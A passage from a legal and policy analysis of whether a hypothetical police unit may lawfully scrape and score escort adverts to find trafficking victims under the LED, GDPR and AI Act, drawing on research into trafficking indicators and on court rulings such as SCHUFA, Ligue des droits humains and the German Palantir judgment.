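The third ground in Article 10 applies only if the data subject, the person whom the data concern, made the data public. If a trafficker publishes an online advert about a woman, the ground doesn't cover the data about her sex life, however many people have read the page, because she didn't make that data public. Nor does it cover data about a client whom somebody else describes, or about a second woman in the photograph.

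A victim might also post an advert herself under threat. The Court of Justice hasn't ruled on coercion under Article 10, but in *Meta Platforms* it asked whether people had explicitly intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make their data accessible to the general public. A woman who posts under threat has taken such an action, but it's hard to say she meaningfully intended the result. A government could reply that "manifestly" refers to what an outsider can see, and that police can't investigate the history of every advert. On that reading, though, the people the unit wants to rescue would lose protection because their traffickers had made the adverts look voluntary.

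Police would rarely know in advance which adverts are voluntary. A coerced advert can look identical to an independent one, and most clues, such as a phone number that several women share, appear only after the software has compared the adverts. Article 4 requires the unit, as controller, to demonstrate compliance, so the doubt counts against it. Relying on this ground for all 200,000 adverts would also be inconsistent, since the ground assumes that everyone published their own data freely, but the unit is copying the adverts because it believes that traffickers control some of them.

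The ground that a person has made the data public is much stronger for an independent adult who advertises openly, but it covers only what she published. In *Schrems* (2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court held that this did not entitle Meta to process data about his orientation that it had obtained elsewhere. Similarly, a woman who advertises under an alias hasn't made public the link between her work and her real name. It is safer to rely on a statute for the whole project and treat publication as one factor in judging proportionality.

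### Clearview and the ban on scraping faces

The EDPB's *Lignes directrices 05/2022 sur l'utilisation de la technologie de reconnaissance faciale* (2023), the French text of its guidelines on police facial recognition, distinguish a photograph from a face template, the biometric data that software can extract from it. A woman who publishes her photograph has not thereby published her face template.

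The American company Clearview AI has ignored the distinction. It copied billions of photographs from websites and social networks, made templates of the faces and sold police access to the database. An officer uploads a picture and receives others that appear to show the same person, with links to the pages they came from. A unit trying to identify a girl in an advert would be tempted to use such a service.

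In February 2021, the Swedish data-protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because employees had used Clearview without authorisation. It found that the police had processed biometric data unlawfully and had not carried out an impact assessment. It ordered them to inform the people whose data they had sent to Clearview, where secrecy rules allowed, and to try to get the data erased. Finland's authority reprimanded its national police later that year, after a unit combating child sexual abuse tried the service. The importance of the unit's aim did not exempt it from the other conditions.

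The French, Italian and Greek authorities have each fined Clearview €20 million under the GDPR, and the Dutch authority has fined it €30.5 million. The company disputes that the GDPR applies to it. The EDPB considers that police use of a database filled by mass, indiscriminate scraping cannot meet the strict necessity test.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. Police are not exempt. The ban would not stop the unit from copying adverts and making photo codes, because that does not create a facial recognition database. It might apply if the unit made a searchable template of every face.

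The unit would take a considerable risk by building a database of images scraped from escort websites, because no court has decided whether such scraping is targeted and so falls outside the ban. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban treat scraping as targeted if a tool collects images only of particular people or a predefined group, which gives some support to the argument that copying only escort websites is targeted. But "everyone who advertises on these sites" is a doubtful group, because the unit doesn't know who they are and suspects almost none of them. If choosing a few websites were enough, a company could also avoid the ban by scraping the internet one site at a time.

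### The photographs in the 200,000 adverts

Whether the unit may process a photograph depends on what it wants to find out. The answers below assume that a statute authorises the project.

| Use of the photographs | Does it use face templates? | Is it strictly necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding copies of a picture | No | Probably, with the short storage periods already described |
| Comparing rooms and furniture | No | Possibly, if a trial finds links that photo codes miss |
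| Comparing every face with every other | Yes | No |
| Sorting adverts by apparent ethnicity | Not always | No, as a general filter |
| Looking for one missing girl | Yes | Possibly, with tight limits |
| Sending a picture to Clearview | Yes | No |

Comparing every face fails because the unit would measure the faces of thousands of people it doesn't suspect, and the person in an advert's photograph is often not the person who posted it. An agency's adverts show many faces, and a stolen photograph can put the same face in the adverts of several strangers. Even if face comparison found some genuine links, the unit would still have to show that comparing phone numbers, texts and photo codes had missed them.

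Saxena compares the general look of photographs, which is less intrusive than measuring faces. But the photographs in the thesis, from adverts in seven US cities, also show the escorts. A model trained on whole pictures might learn to use skin colour or body shape as well as lighting and furniture. The unit could test this by removing the people from the pictures and checking how many correct links the model still finds.

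Ethnicity may be relevant in a particular investigation. If a victim reports that a gang advertises Hungarian women with a certain phrase, officers could search for that phrase and nationality. Using ethnicity to rank all 200,000 adverts would be much harder to justify, and could also breach the LED's ban on discriminatory profiling. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race or sexual orientation, with an exception for some law-enforcement uses. Police who rely on that exception must still satisfy Article 10 of the LED.

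The search for a missing girl is the hardest case. Suppose police have her photograph and good reason to believe that someone is advertising her. To find her, the software must make a template of every face it searches, including those of women who have no connection with her. Each template is biometric data, even if the software deletes it a second later. If there are 300 recent adverts in one city, two officers could look through them in an afternoon, so face recognition isn't strictly necessary. But if she could be in any of 20,000 adverts across the country, a manual search might take too long to protect her.

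In that situation the unit would have a strong case, provided that a statute allowed face comparison for serious offences. Officers should record why they need this particular search, limit it to recent adverts from places where she might be, and immediately delete every template that doesn't match. The unit would also have a good argument that the AI Act's ban doesn't apply, because it would be looking for one known person and would not keep a database of everyone else's faces.

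## How reliable are trafficking scores, and what accuracy does the law require?

A tool that uses only lawfully processed data can still be wrong about people. Article 4(1)(d) of the LED requires police data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, but it sets no minimum success rate for software. This rule is easy to apply to a phone number, which the software has either copied correctly or not, but harder to apply to a trafficking score of 0.8, which is an estimate of something the police don't know.

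If the software presents a score of 0.8 as a probability, about 80 of every 100 adverts with that score should turn out to involve trafficking. If only 15 do, the score is inaccurate as a probability, though it may still put the adverts in a useful order. A police lawyer might argue that the score is accurate as long as 0.8 is what the software calculated. Recital 30 gives this some support. It applies the accuracy rule only to the fact that a witness made a statement, because the statement itself can't always be verified. But a score is the force's own claim, and police can test it, at least in principle.

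Article 7 requires police to separate, as far as possible, data based on facts from data based on personal assessments. For example, a phone number shared by two adverts is a fact, while the conclusion that one man controls both women is an assessment. A computer's estimate is hard to classify because no person made it. The paper *The Law Enforcement Directive* lists the line between facts and opinions among three conceptual problems that leave it unclear how the directive should work in practice. It is safer to treat a score as an assessment, since people chose the examples and warning signs behind it. The unit should therefore record that a named version of the software gave an advert a certain score on a certain date. It should not write "trafficking victim" in a woman's file, because that would repeat the mistake the Geneva police made with Sabrina Khelili.

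Article 7 also requires the unit to check the quality of the data, as far as practicable, before it passes the list on, and to add the information another police force needs to judge how reliable and current the data are. The unit should therefore tell the specialist in the receiving force how often the tool is wrong. If the unit later discovers that it sent incorrect data, it must tell the recipient without delay.

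Article 4(1)(a) also requires processing to be fair. The directive doesn't define fairness, but a tool whose mistakes fall mainly on one group is hard to call fair. Article 8 allows processing only when it is necessary for a police task. A tool that can't help find trafficking isn't necessary for finding it, however important the aim, so research on whether scores work is also evidence about whether they are lawful.

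### Most adverts show a warning sign

One common way to score adverts is to count warning signs, called indicators. Ibanez and Gazan did this for Hawaii adverts on Backpage, a US classified-advertising site. Their seven signs included different ages or aliases in different adverts, references to nationality or ethnicity, and frequent moves. They found at least one sign in 82% of the escort adverts, according to *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market* (Giommoni and Ikwu, 2021).

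Giommoni and Ikwu got almost the same result for the United Kingdom. In the first week of February 2020, they copied every active profile on the country's largest site for sex workers. They kept 17,362 adverts by women who offered in-person services to men, and looked for ten signs of trafficking drawn mostly from a United Nations list, such as a phone number that appears in several adverts. About 81% of the adverts showed at least one sign, but only 1.7% showed three or more.

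If the invented unit's 200,000 adverts were similar to those Giommoni and Ikwu studied, requiring one sign would flag about 162,000 of them. Requiring three would flag about 3,400, which officers could work through. But Giommoni and Ikwu did not investigate whether anyone behind the adverts was a victim, so their figures can't show that three signs are better evidence than one.

There are ordinary reasons why the signs are so common. In *Between Opportunities, Anti-Trafficking, and Techno-Solutionist Pushes*, a study of online adverts in Italy, Buonaguidi (2025) explains that sex workers may run several adverts with different pictures and personal details. Many also emphasise their ethnicity because clients look for it. A woman who is 24 in one advert and 29 in another may be trying to reach more clients.

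### Which signs predicted trafficking in closed cases?

Researchers can test a possible sign of trafficking only on adverts whose background somebody has investigated. *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022), funded by the US Department of Justice, covers 1,586 adverts from 318 closed cases in seven US states. For the cases it collected itself, Lugo-Graulich's team read the files to decide whether the facts met the federal definition of sex trafficking. The team then tested 27 possible signs and found that four strongly predicted trafficking when it controlled for the others.

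The table shows some of the results reported in *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich and Meyer, 2021).

| Sign in the advert | Link with trafficking |
|---|---|
| Phone number disguised with symbols, words or spaces | Almost 12 times as likely, but no significant link in massage adverts |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | Over 5 times as likely, but no significant link in massage adverts |
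| Assurances such as "100% professional" | Over 4 times as likely |
| Words suggesting youth | Over 4 times as likely, but possibly an effect of how police chose cases |
| Prices, client screening or several women | No significant link |
| Availability at all hours | 10% less likely |
| Phrases such as "new in town" | Over 70% less likely |

Investigators told Lugo-Graulich and Meyer that a young-looking face was one of their main reasons for looking into an advert. Yet photographs of people who looked suspiciously young were three to four times as common in adverts without trafficking, or with an unclear outcome, as in trafficking adverts. The researchers point out that people use filters to look younger, and that the photograph may not show the person being advertised.

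This is much stronger evidence than a count of signs, but it is a poor basis for scoring 200,000 adverts. Of the adverts in the sample, 79% came from trafficking cases and only 9%, or about 140, clearly came from cases without trafficking. The other 12% came from cases whose outcome was unknown. Police had already selected all these cases for investigation, often by searching for words that suggest youth. Most of the cases had closed before 2019, and sex workers and traffickers in Europe may advertise differently.

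"Almost 12 times as likely" also sounds stronger than it is. The team used logistic regression, which normally compares odds. If 1% of adverts with an ordinary phone number involve trafficking, odds twelve times as high would mean that about 11% of adverts with a disguised number do, and roughly nine in ten would not. Traffickers disguise numbers to avoid web scrapers, but an independent sex worker who has read PIC Amsterdam's warnings about police harvesting of adverts has good reason to do the same.

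The unit also cannot use a sign merely because it predicts trafficking. Ethnicity predicted trafficking in this sample, but it is still subject to the limits on sensitive data.

### What the Memex researchers found in their own data

Software can also learn signs of trafficking from examples, and its reliability then depends on who chose the examples. *Always Lurking* (Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in the data behind Memex, the US search platform. The researchers had 601,051 labelled adverts. The trafficking examples came largely from cases that police had shared. The researchers had far fewer confirmed examples without trafficking, so they added adverts chosen at random, assuming that trafficking is rare.

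The two sets therefore differed in ways that had nothing to do with trafficking. If most of the police cases came from a few cities, a model could learn to treat the names of those cities as signs of trafficking. It could also learn to treat a Backpage listing as a sign, because Backpage supplied 52% of the trafficking examples and 45% of the others. Copied text caused a further problem, because a model can score well by memorising adverts that appear in almost identical form in both the training and test data.

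Hundman and colleagues proposed choosing the comparison adverts to match the places and websites in the police cases, removing place names, and keeping near-copies together. They also preferred simpler models that people could inspect. Police users wanted specific clues more than a single score, so the team began adding clues to the Memex search system, including frequent movement and several women in one advert.

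This fits Article 7 well, because an officer can check a clue against the advert. But a clue that is easy to check can still be useless. When Lugo-Graulich's team later tested similar signs, adverts for several women were no more likely than others to involve trafficking, and adverts with phrases about movement were less likely to. That result concerns the wording of adverts, so a travel pattern that police reconstruct from many adverts might be more informative.

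### What a linking model's 98% measures

A linking model can be very accurate without detecting any trafficking. Saxena trained models on Backpage adverts posted in seven US cities between December 2015 and April 2016. The best model used both text and photographs, and reached a macro-F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 when choosing among posters whose adverts were in its training data. An F1 score combines the share of adverts attributed to a poster that really are that poster's with the share of the poster's adverts that the model finds. "Macro" means that every poster counts equally in the average, whether they placed five adverts or 500.

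The invented unit would mostly deal with posters its model had never seen. Saxena tested something closer to this by training on one US region and searching for adverts by the same poster in three others. For a poster with ten other adverts in the collection, the measure, R-Precision, is the share of the first ten results that are by that poster. The average was 0.74 for text and 0.15 for photographs. A unit that relied on the look of photographs would therefore get mostly wrong matches.

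Even the 0.98 may be too high. Saxena acknowledges that near-duplicate adverts remained in the data, a problem the Memex researchers also had. He also paired each text with every photograph in its advert, so the model may have been trained on some of the test texts.

A more basic limit is that the labels use shared phone numbers to identify posters. The test counts two independent women who share a phone as one poster and a trafficker with two unconnected phones as two, so a model that correctly links his adverts is scored as wrong. The method also needs adverts that contain a phone number. Only 37% of the Backpage adverts had identifiers such as a phone number or an email address. Police would most like to compare writing style in the rest, where nobody has measured how well the model works.

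Above all, these labels contain no information about trafficking. A perfect model would group the adverts of an escort agency, a cooperative of sex workers and a trafficking gang equally well. *An Automated Methodology for Digital Investigations of Exploitation in the Sex Market* (Kjellgren, 2023) linked 213,693 British adverts through phone numbers and user accounts. One network had 3,180 adverts, 399 phone numbers and 164 accounts over about 450 days. Although this network looks highly organised, Kjellgren says police can't judge whether it involves exploitation without information from outside the internet.

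Linking errors can also affect the score. If the unit's software wrongly links two women who are strangers, one in Lyon and one in Lille, it may appear that one person controls both, or that they are one woman who is constantly moving. The scoring tool would then count this false appearance as a warning sign.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Trafficking is probably uncommon among the 200,000 adverts, and this affects the results more than people tend to expect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of the adverts involve trafficking, and that the tool catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

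- Trafficking is behind 2,000 adverts, and the tool flags 1,800 of them.
- The other 198,000 adverts are harmless in this respect, and the tool flags 9,900 of them.
- Officers receive 11,700 flagged adverts, of which about 15% really involve trafficking.

The tool classifies about 190,000 of the 200,000 adverts correctly, so a supplier could truthfully call it 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The unit should instead ask what share of the flags are right and how many victims the tool misses. Both figures depend heavily on the assumptions.

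| Adverts that involve trafficking | Other adverts wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1,800 | 9,900 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 1,800 | 1,980 | 48% |
| 5% | 5% | 9,000 | 9,500 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 180 | 9,990 | 2% |

A real unit would not know which row applied to it. Hundman and colleagues point out that only an investigation can confirm a risk score, so reading the advert is not enough. The unit could investigate a random sample of flagged adverts to learn how many flags are right. To learn how many victims the tool misses, it would also have to investigate adverts that the tool did not flag, which would intrude on women whom nobody suspects of anything. Using closed cases would avoid that intrusion, but they over-represent the kinds of trafficking that police already know how to find.

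The average error rate can also hide unfairness. Suppose migrant women placed a quarter of the 198,000 adverts that don't involve trafficking, and the tool wrongly flags 14% of their adverts but 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 5%, but migrant women's adverts account for 70% of the false alarms. The unit would see this only if it checked error rates for separate groups. That check may require sensitive data about ethnicity or nationality, so the unit should run it on a small, protected sample.

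### Can a tool that is usually wrong be necessary?

The Court of Justice has accepted a system with a similar error rate. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, C-817/19), it considered the EU directive under which airlines send passenger data to national police units for automated checks. In 2018 and 2019, staff who reviewed the matches found that at least five out of six people identified had been flagged wrongly. The Court held that this limited the system's suitability for fighting terrorism and serious crime but did not make it unsuitable, because the system had already helped to identify passengers who posed a risk. It added that suitability depended essentially on staff properly checking the automated results.

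So the unit would not fail the necessity test merely because 85% of its flags were wrong. A flagged advert in the main example is still about 15 times as likely to involve trafficking as one picked at random, which helps officers decide what to read first. But the unit has a harder case to make than the airline scheme did, because the passenger-data directive forbids the use of sensitive data, whereas almost everything in an escort advert is sensitive. The unit must therefore show strict necessity. It would need evidence that scoring finds victims whom officers would miss if they spent the same time on tips or on phone numbers given by known victims.

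Researchers disagree about whether police should score adverts when they have no existing case. Giommoni and Ikwu argue that no set of signs in an advert proves trafficking, and they criticise earlier authors who implied otherwise. They still recommend their ten signs as a first screening, partly because it could protect legitimate sex workers from unwanted police attention. Kjellgren expects the opposite effect, because a suspicious advert may lead to a police welfare visit, which can frighten a sex worker, disrupt her business and make her less willing to report exploitation. He would use adverts mainly to add detail to investigations that already have other evidence, and the detectives he consulted responded positively to this approach.

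Buonaguidi makes the more fundamental objection that believing algorithms can identify victims is techno-solutionism, which treats a complicated social problem as if the right software could solve it. People who use adverts as leads can partly answer her, because they don't have to claim that software can identify anyone. Hundman and colleagues report that Memex tools contributed to at least three prosecutions in about a year and to the rescue of more than 25 victims. This is good evidence that being able to search old adverts helps, but it doesn't show how much the risk scores added.

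The arithmetic supports Kjellgren's approach. Suppose that a victim gives police a phone number, that officers find 200 connected adverts, and that half of these involve trafficking. The same tool would now flag 90 adverts correctly and five wrongly, so about 95% of its flags would be right. This share is higher only because the officers started from a group in which trafficking is common. However, the approach finds only victims connected to cases police already know about, so a limited search for unknown victims is still defensible, provided that officers make the first check from a desk, without visiting anyone.

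A flag alone should not change how police classify anyone. Under Article 6 of the LED, police need "serious grounds for believing" that someone is an offender to classify them as a suspect, and a 15% chance falls well short of that. The victim category is broader because it includes people who could be victims, but it still requires "certain facts" suggesting that they could be. An officer might find such facts by reading the advert and checking other records.

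If the officer finds nothing, the unit must correct or erase the flag and tell anyone who received it. Even a correct flag can go out of date. Lugo-Graulich and Meyer note that a person may work under a trafficker's control at one time and independently at another, so a flag from March is weak evidence about their situation in September.

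## What may police do on the strength of a computer-generated score?

A wrong or outdated flag does most of its harm when police act on it. Article 11 of the LED therefore requires EU member states to ban decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person.

This covers only uses of a score that have an adverse legal effect on someone or affect them significantly. A computer-issued order forbidding a man to contact a woman would have an adverse legal effect on him. A police visit doesn't change anyone's legal position, but it can significantly affect a sex worker if her landlord sees it. Moving an advert up an officer's reading list normally has neither effect.

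A state may make an exception by law if the law contains appropriate safeguards. These must include at least a right to human intervention, meaning that someone at the police force looks at the case. This right is of little use to people who don't know that software made the decision, and police can often withhold that information while they investigate.

Article 22 of the GDPR contains a similar ban, with some differences that matter for the dispute described below.

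| | GDPR | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that count | Legal effects, or similarly significant ones | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones |
| Exceptions | A contract, explicit consent, or a law with safeguards | Only a law with safeguards |
| Use of sensitive data | Explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, plus safeguards | Suitable safeguards |
| Right to learn the logic behind the decision | Yes, in Article 15 | No express right |

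Article 11(3) of the LED also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. National law can't make exceptions, and the ban applies even if an officer takes the final decision. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the data-policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ban also covers indirect discrimination. Suppose the invented unit removes ethnicity from its tool, but the tool adds points for broken English and so flags far more adverts by women from one ethnic group. The unit would then need an objective justification for scoring broken English, and evidence that it predicts trafficking.

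### Is the score already the decision?

A police force can argue that Article 11 doesn't apply to its tool because the software only prepares a decision that an officer takes. The German credit agency SCHUFA made much the same argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023, C-634/21).

A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

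The Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The score therefore played a "determining role". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain how SCHUFA calculated the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank wouldn't know. The Court also held that the ban on such decisions applies even if the person concerned doesn't invoke it.

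Critics of police scoring have good reasons to rely on this judgment. The LED, like the GDPR, refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing", and a police force can disrupt someone's life at least as much as a bank can. The Court has also used GDPR judgments to interpret other LED provisions, such as the principle of data minimisation.

The police can reply that their facts differ. The Court relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders draw on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and an officer who reads a flagged advert and usually takes no action is not in the position of a bank that almost always refuses a loan when the score is poor. The police can also reply that a single force may both calculate the score and act on it, so the person knows which authority to challenge. Part of the Court's reasoning about a gap in protection also has no direct equivalent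 under the LED, which gives the person no express right to learn the logic behind the score.

The second reply has two weaknesses. The gap reappears when the unit sends its ranked list to another force, whose officers see a score of 0.8 but not how the tool produced it. A person with fewer rights to an explanation also needs the ban more. The reply about the facts is better, but it means the answer depends on what officers do with the scores. If they visit almost everyone above 0.8 and nobody below it, calling the tool "decision support" shouldn't take it outside Article 11. But if they reject most flags for reasons they can state, it is hard to say that the software decided.

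### The airline passenger cases

The Court had already considered automated checks by public authorities in two cases about airline passengers. In Opinion 1/15, the CJEU (2017) examined a draft agreement under which airlines would send booking data to Canada, where officials would analyse it automatically before passengers arrived. The Commission reported that this processing had helped Canada to arrest 178 people among 28 million travellers in one year, or about one in 157,000. The Court still accepted that the scheme could help to protect public security.

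But the Court found that software working on unverified data was bound to make mistakes. The criteria therefore had to be specific and reliable enough to pick out people who might be under reasonable suspicion. An official also had to re-examine each match before Canada took any measure against a passenger, and no such measure could rest "solely and decisively" on the automated result. The later reasoning about SCHUFA is similar, because an official who approves every automated result makes those results decisive. The Court refused to allow any transfer of sensitive data. It said that treating a characteristic such as ethnicity or religion as relevant, regardless of what the traveller had done, would violate fundamental rights.

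*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19, built on that opinion. Under the EU's own passenger-data directive, staff of a national unit review every automated match, and only matches that survive the review go to the police or other authorities. The CJEU upheld the directive despite the high share of false matches, but only by interpreting it strictly:

- The criteria must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and must include circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt.
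- They must not put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, even if the wording is neutral.
- The unit must review the criteria regularly and use its experience to reduce false matches.
- Staff must check each match against clear, objective rules and keep records. They may not pass it on if they find no reasonable suspicion or have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
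- The authority that receives a match must, where the two differ, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the computer's.

The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that people may be unable to find out why an opaque program produced a match. A reviewer then can't check the match properly, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter.

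#### Do these rulings bind other police tools?

The passenger-data rules don't directly bind a tool for escort adverts. The word "pre-determined" doesn't appear in the LED, which the EU adopted on the same day as the passenger-data directive. A police lawyer could reasonably argue that legislators knew how to impose this limit and chose to do so only for airline data.

However, most of the Court's other requirements come from the Charter, which also governs how states apply the LED. In the study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, EDRi reads C-817/19 as requiring the LED to be interpreted consistently with the Charter, although it makes this point about people's rights to information and access, not about scores. There is therefore a strong case for requiring individual review, protection against discrimination and a real chance to challenge the result whenever a police tool picks out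 previously unsuspected people. The case is arguably stronger for tools applied to adverts than for the airline scheme, because the airline scheme excludes sensitive data.

It is less clear how much machine learning the police may use. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the Court's language as aimed at limiting the use of self-learning algorithms to develop criteria. A model that engineers train, test and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so it falls outside the narrowest reading of the ban. But if it combines thousands of numerical weights, an officer may still be unable to say why it flagged an advert, and the Court's concern about remedies would remain. The unit would face less legal risk if people approved every new version and the software showed which features of an advert had raised its score. It should not let the tool adjust itself overnight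 in response to what officers clicked on.

The ruling also raises doubts about comparing adverts with police files. The CJEU allowed passenger data to be compared only with databases of people or objects that are wanted or under an alert. It was concerned that wider searches could become data mining and produce a detailed profile of someone merely because they planned to fly. If that reasoning extends to adverts, the unit could justify checking them against a list of wanted traffickers much more easily than against every old witness statement.

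### What counts as a human check?

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch supervisory authority requires human intervention to contribute meaningfully to a decision rather than be merely symbolic. One test is how much time the reviewer has. In the earlier example, the tool flagged 11,700 adverts, about 15% of which involved trafficking. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 1,950 hours, more than a year's work for one officer. An officer given a month to check them all would have less than a minute for each advert.

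Reviewers are probably also deferring to the computer if they confirm 90% of flags when only 15% are right. The comparison is imperfect, because an officer at a desk often can't tell whether an advert involves trafficking. The force could therefore mix in some unflagged adverts without telling the reviewers. If they found those just as suspicious, their approval of the flagged ones would be very little evidence that the flags were right.

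A useful procedure would have the officer read the advert before seeing its score, look for innocent explanations and write down the facts that led to her conclusion. She would need the authority to reject a flag without asking a superior. She would also need to know how often the tool is wrong, because people tend to trust a computer's answer too much.

Checking cases one at a time can't replace testing the whole system, because a reviewer may not notice a pattern of errors. The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether people would reoffend. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch justice ministry told the service to adjust the tool or stop using it.

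Officers who review only flagged adverts also never see the adverts involving trafficking that the tool missed, of which there are 200 in the same example. It would be hard to argue that leaving an advert off a list is a "decision" about the victim under Article 11, but the consequences for her may be worse than those of a false alarm. The force should at least not ignore a tip because of a low score.

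### The AI Act's ban on predicting who will offend

Article 11 of the LED regulates decisions, but the AI Act can prohibit a tool even if an officer makes every decision. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems for assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or from the person's traits and characteristics. The ban doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

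The word "already" matters for the unit because its tool produces a score before an officer looks for facts. A detective who has a victim's statement and then uses software to search a suspect's adverts starts with a fact. Careful review of the unit's score may satisfy Article 11 of the LED, but without prior facts, there is no existing human assessment for the score to support.

Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, a prediction also falls outside the ban if it rests on something more than profiling, but the additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful. The Commission thinks the ban probably covers a tool that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. The ban wouldn't cover software that picks out suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd, if a person then meaningfully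 assesses the result. Predictions about places are generally outside the ban too, so this rule would allow a tool that maps cities with unusual numbers of new adverts. If the tool then used a city's score to rate individuals, the ban could apply.

The guidelines don't bind courts, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each system needs its own assessment. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action under them.

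#### On which side does advert scoring fall?

A score that estimates whether the woman in an advert is a victim is outside this ban, because it doesn't predict whether she will commit a crime. A simple count of warning signs may not be an AI system under the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Article 11 of the LED would still apply to both.

The answer changes if the tool scores the person who posted the advert as a presumed trafficker. The Commission accepts that the ban concerns predictions, which in principle are about the future, but its guidelines also include offences that someone may be committing now. A trafficker who controls a woman usually still does so while the advert is online, so for current adverts the unit probably can't rely on the argument that it is detecting past crimes.

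In its guidelines, the European Commission gives an example very close to this case, in which police ask a company to combine registers, bank transactions, communications and location data to predict who might be a trafficking offender. The Commission says this could be prohibited if all the conditions are met. It also counts software as profiling when the software builds a description of a typical offender from past cases and applies it to someone new. A model trained on convicted traffickers' adverts works this way.

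The unit's best argument is that it scores what people have done, such as placing adverts for eight women in five cities, rather than their nationality or the street they live in. This argument has some force, because the ban is meant to ensure that people are judged on their actual behaviour. Yet the legal definition of profiling includes predictions about behaviour, and an agency or a group of independent women might place the same eight adverts. The shared phone number is objective and verifiable, but it isn't directly linked to a crime until other evidence connects it to one, such as a victim's statement that her exploiter used it.

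The unit should therefore not rank people who post adverts by how likely they are to be traffickers if it doesn't already suspect them. It could score adverts to find possible victims, and use software to examine someone who posted an advert once officers have facts against him. It couldn't avoid the ban by calling its ranking an "advert score" if officers used it to choose suspects.

### Four things officers might do with a high score

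How opening a file affects the woman depends on what the file does. If the software creates a task for an officer to read the advert within a week, the effect is slight. But if it automatically records her as a possible victim in a database that other forces search, a traffic officer might question her about it two years later. That could significantly affect her, so the force would need a law authorising the automated entry, with safeguards. It is better for the software to create only the task, and for an officer to read the advert and check for other facts before deciding whether to open a file under her name.

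A welfare visit is harder to judge because police mean it to help, and it may be a victim's only chance to speak to someone safely. But if officers visited every woman behind a flagged advert without further checks, most visits would be false alarms, and some could lead to a woman losing her home. If officers chose whom to visit from the list alone, *SCHUFA* would support treating the score as the decision. An officer should therefore have a reason for the visit that she could explain without mentioning the score, such as a message in which someone asks for help. She could then consider whether a charity that sex workers trust should make contact instead. Someone must still check for such a reason in an emergency, though the check can take minutes.

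A search of a home or phone has an adverse legal effect, and national law normally requires specific grounds for suspicion. A judge's approval isn't enough if the police give her only a score, because she can't assess what the number means. The application should set out the facts behind the score, explain that software found the connection, and include anything that points towards an innocent explanation. Scores are more reliable among adverts connected with a phone number that a victim gave the police, but the police could then usually rely on the victim's statement and the matching adverts without the score.

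Prosecutors should not charge anyone because of a score. Article 11 could in theory allow a national law that permits automated decisions, but such a charge would still conflict with the presumption of innocence and the right to a fair trial. A score reflects what happened in other people's cases and can't prove what this defendant did. The adverts themselves may be evidence, as they were in the Dutch trial in 2022, if prosecutors can show who placed them.

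The defence may still need to know how the tool worked, for example to argue that a false link led police to the wrong man. In C-817/19, the CJEU held that a court reviewing a decision against a passenger must be able to examine the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applied them, and that the passenger must be able to do the same unless state security is at risk. If this carries over to criminal cases that began with an advert score, a police force that bought its software would need a contract that lets it disclose how the score was calculated. Otherwise the supplier could refuse, as SCHUFA did, to reveal the factors because they are a trade secret.

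## What has Germany's Constitutional Court required of police data-analysis software?

Police in several German states already use commercial data-analysis software that joins separate police databases and searches them together for connections. On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, ruled on the laws that Hesse and Hamburg had passed for such software (1 BvR 1547/19 and 1 BvR 2634/20). It held that both laws let police analyse people's data too early, before anything pointed to a particular danger, but it didn't ban the technology.

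### Hesse's platform and the people who challenged it

Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA, according to the English text of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023). The state parliament added a legal basis, Section 25a of the police act, in 2018. Hamburg copied most of that section into its own law in 2019 but had not yet used the power.

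The platform automatically took in data from three police systems. One held law-enforcement records and another held data stored for future investigations. The third, a case-management system, recorded nearly everything officers dealt with, including traffic accidents, so it included data on witnesses and people who had filed complaints. Police also analysed the contents of seized phones and records of which phones had connected to a particular mobile-phone mast. The federal data-protection commissioner told the court that one mast query produced about 100,000 pieces of data.

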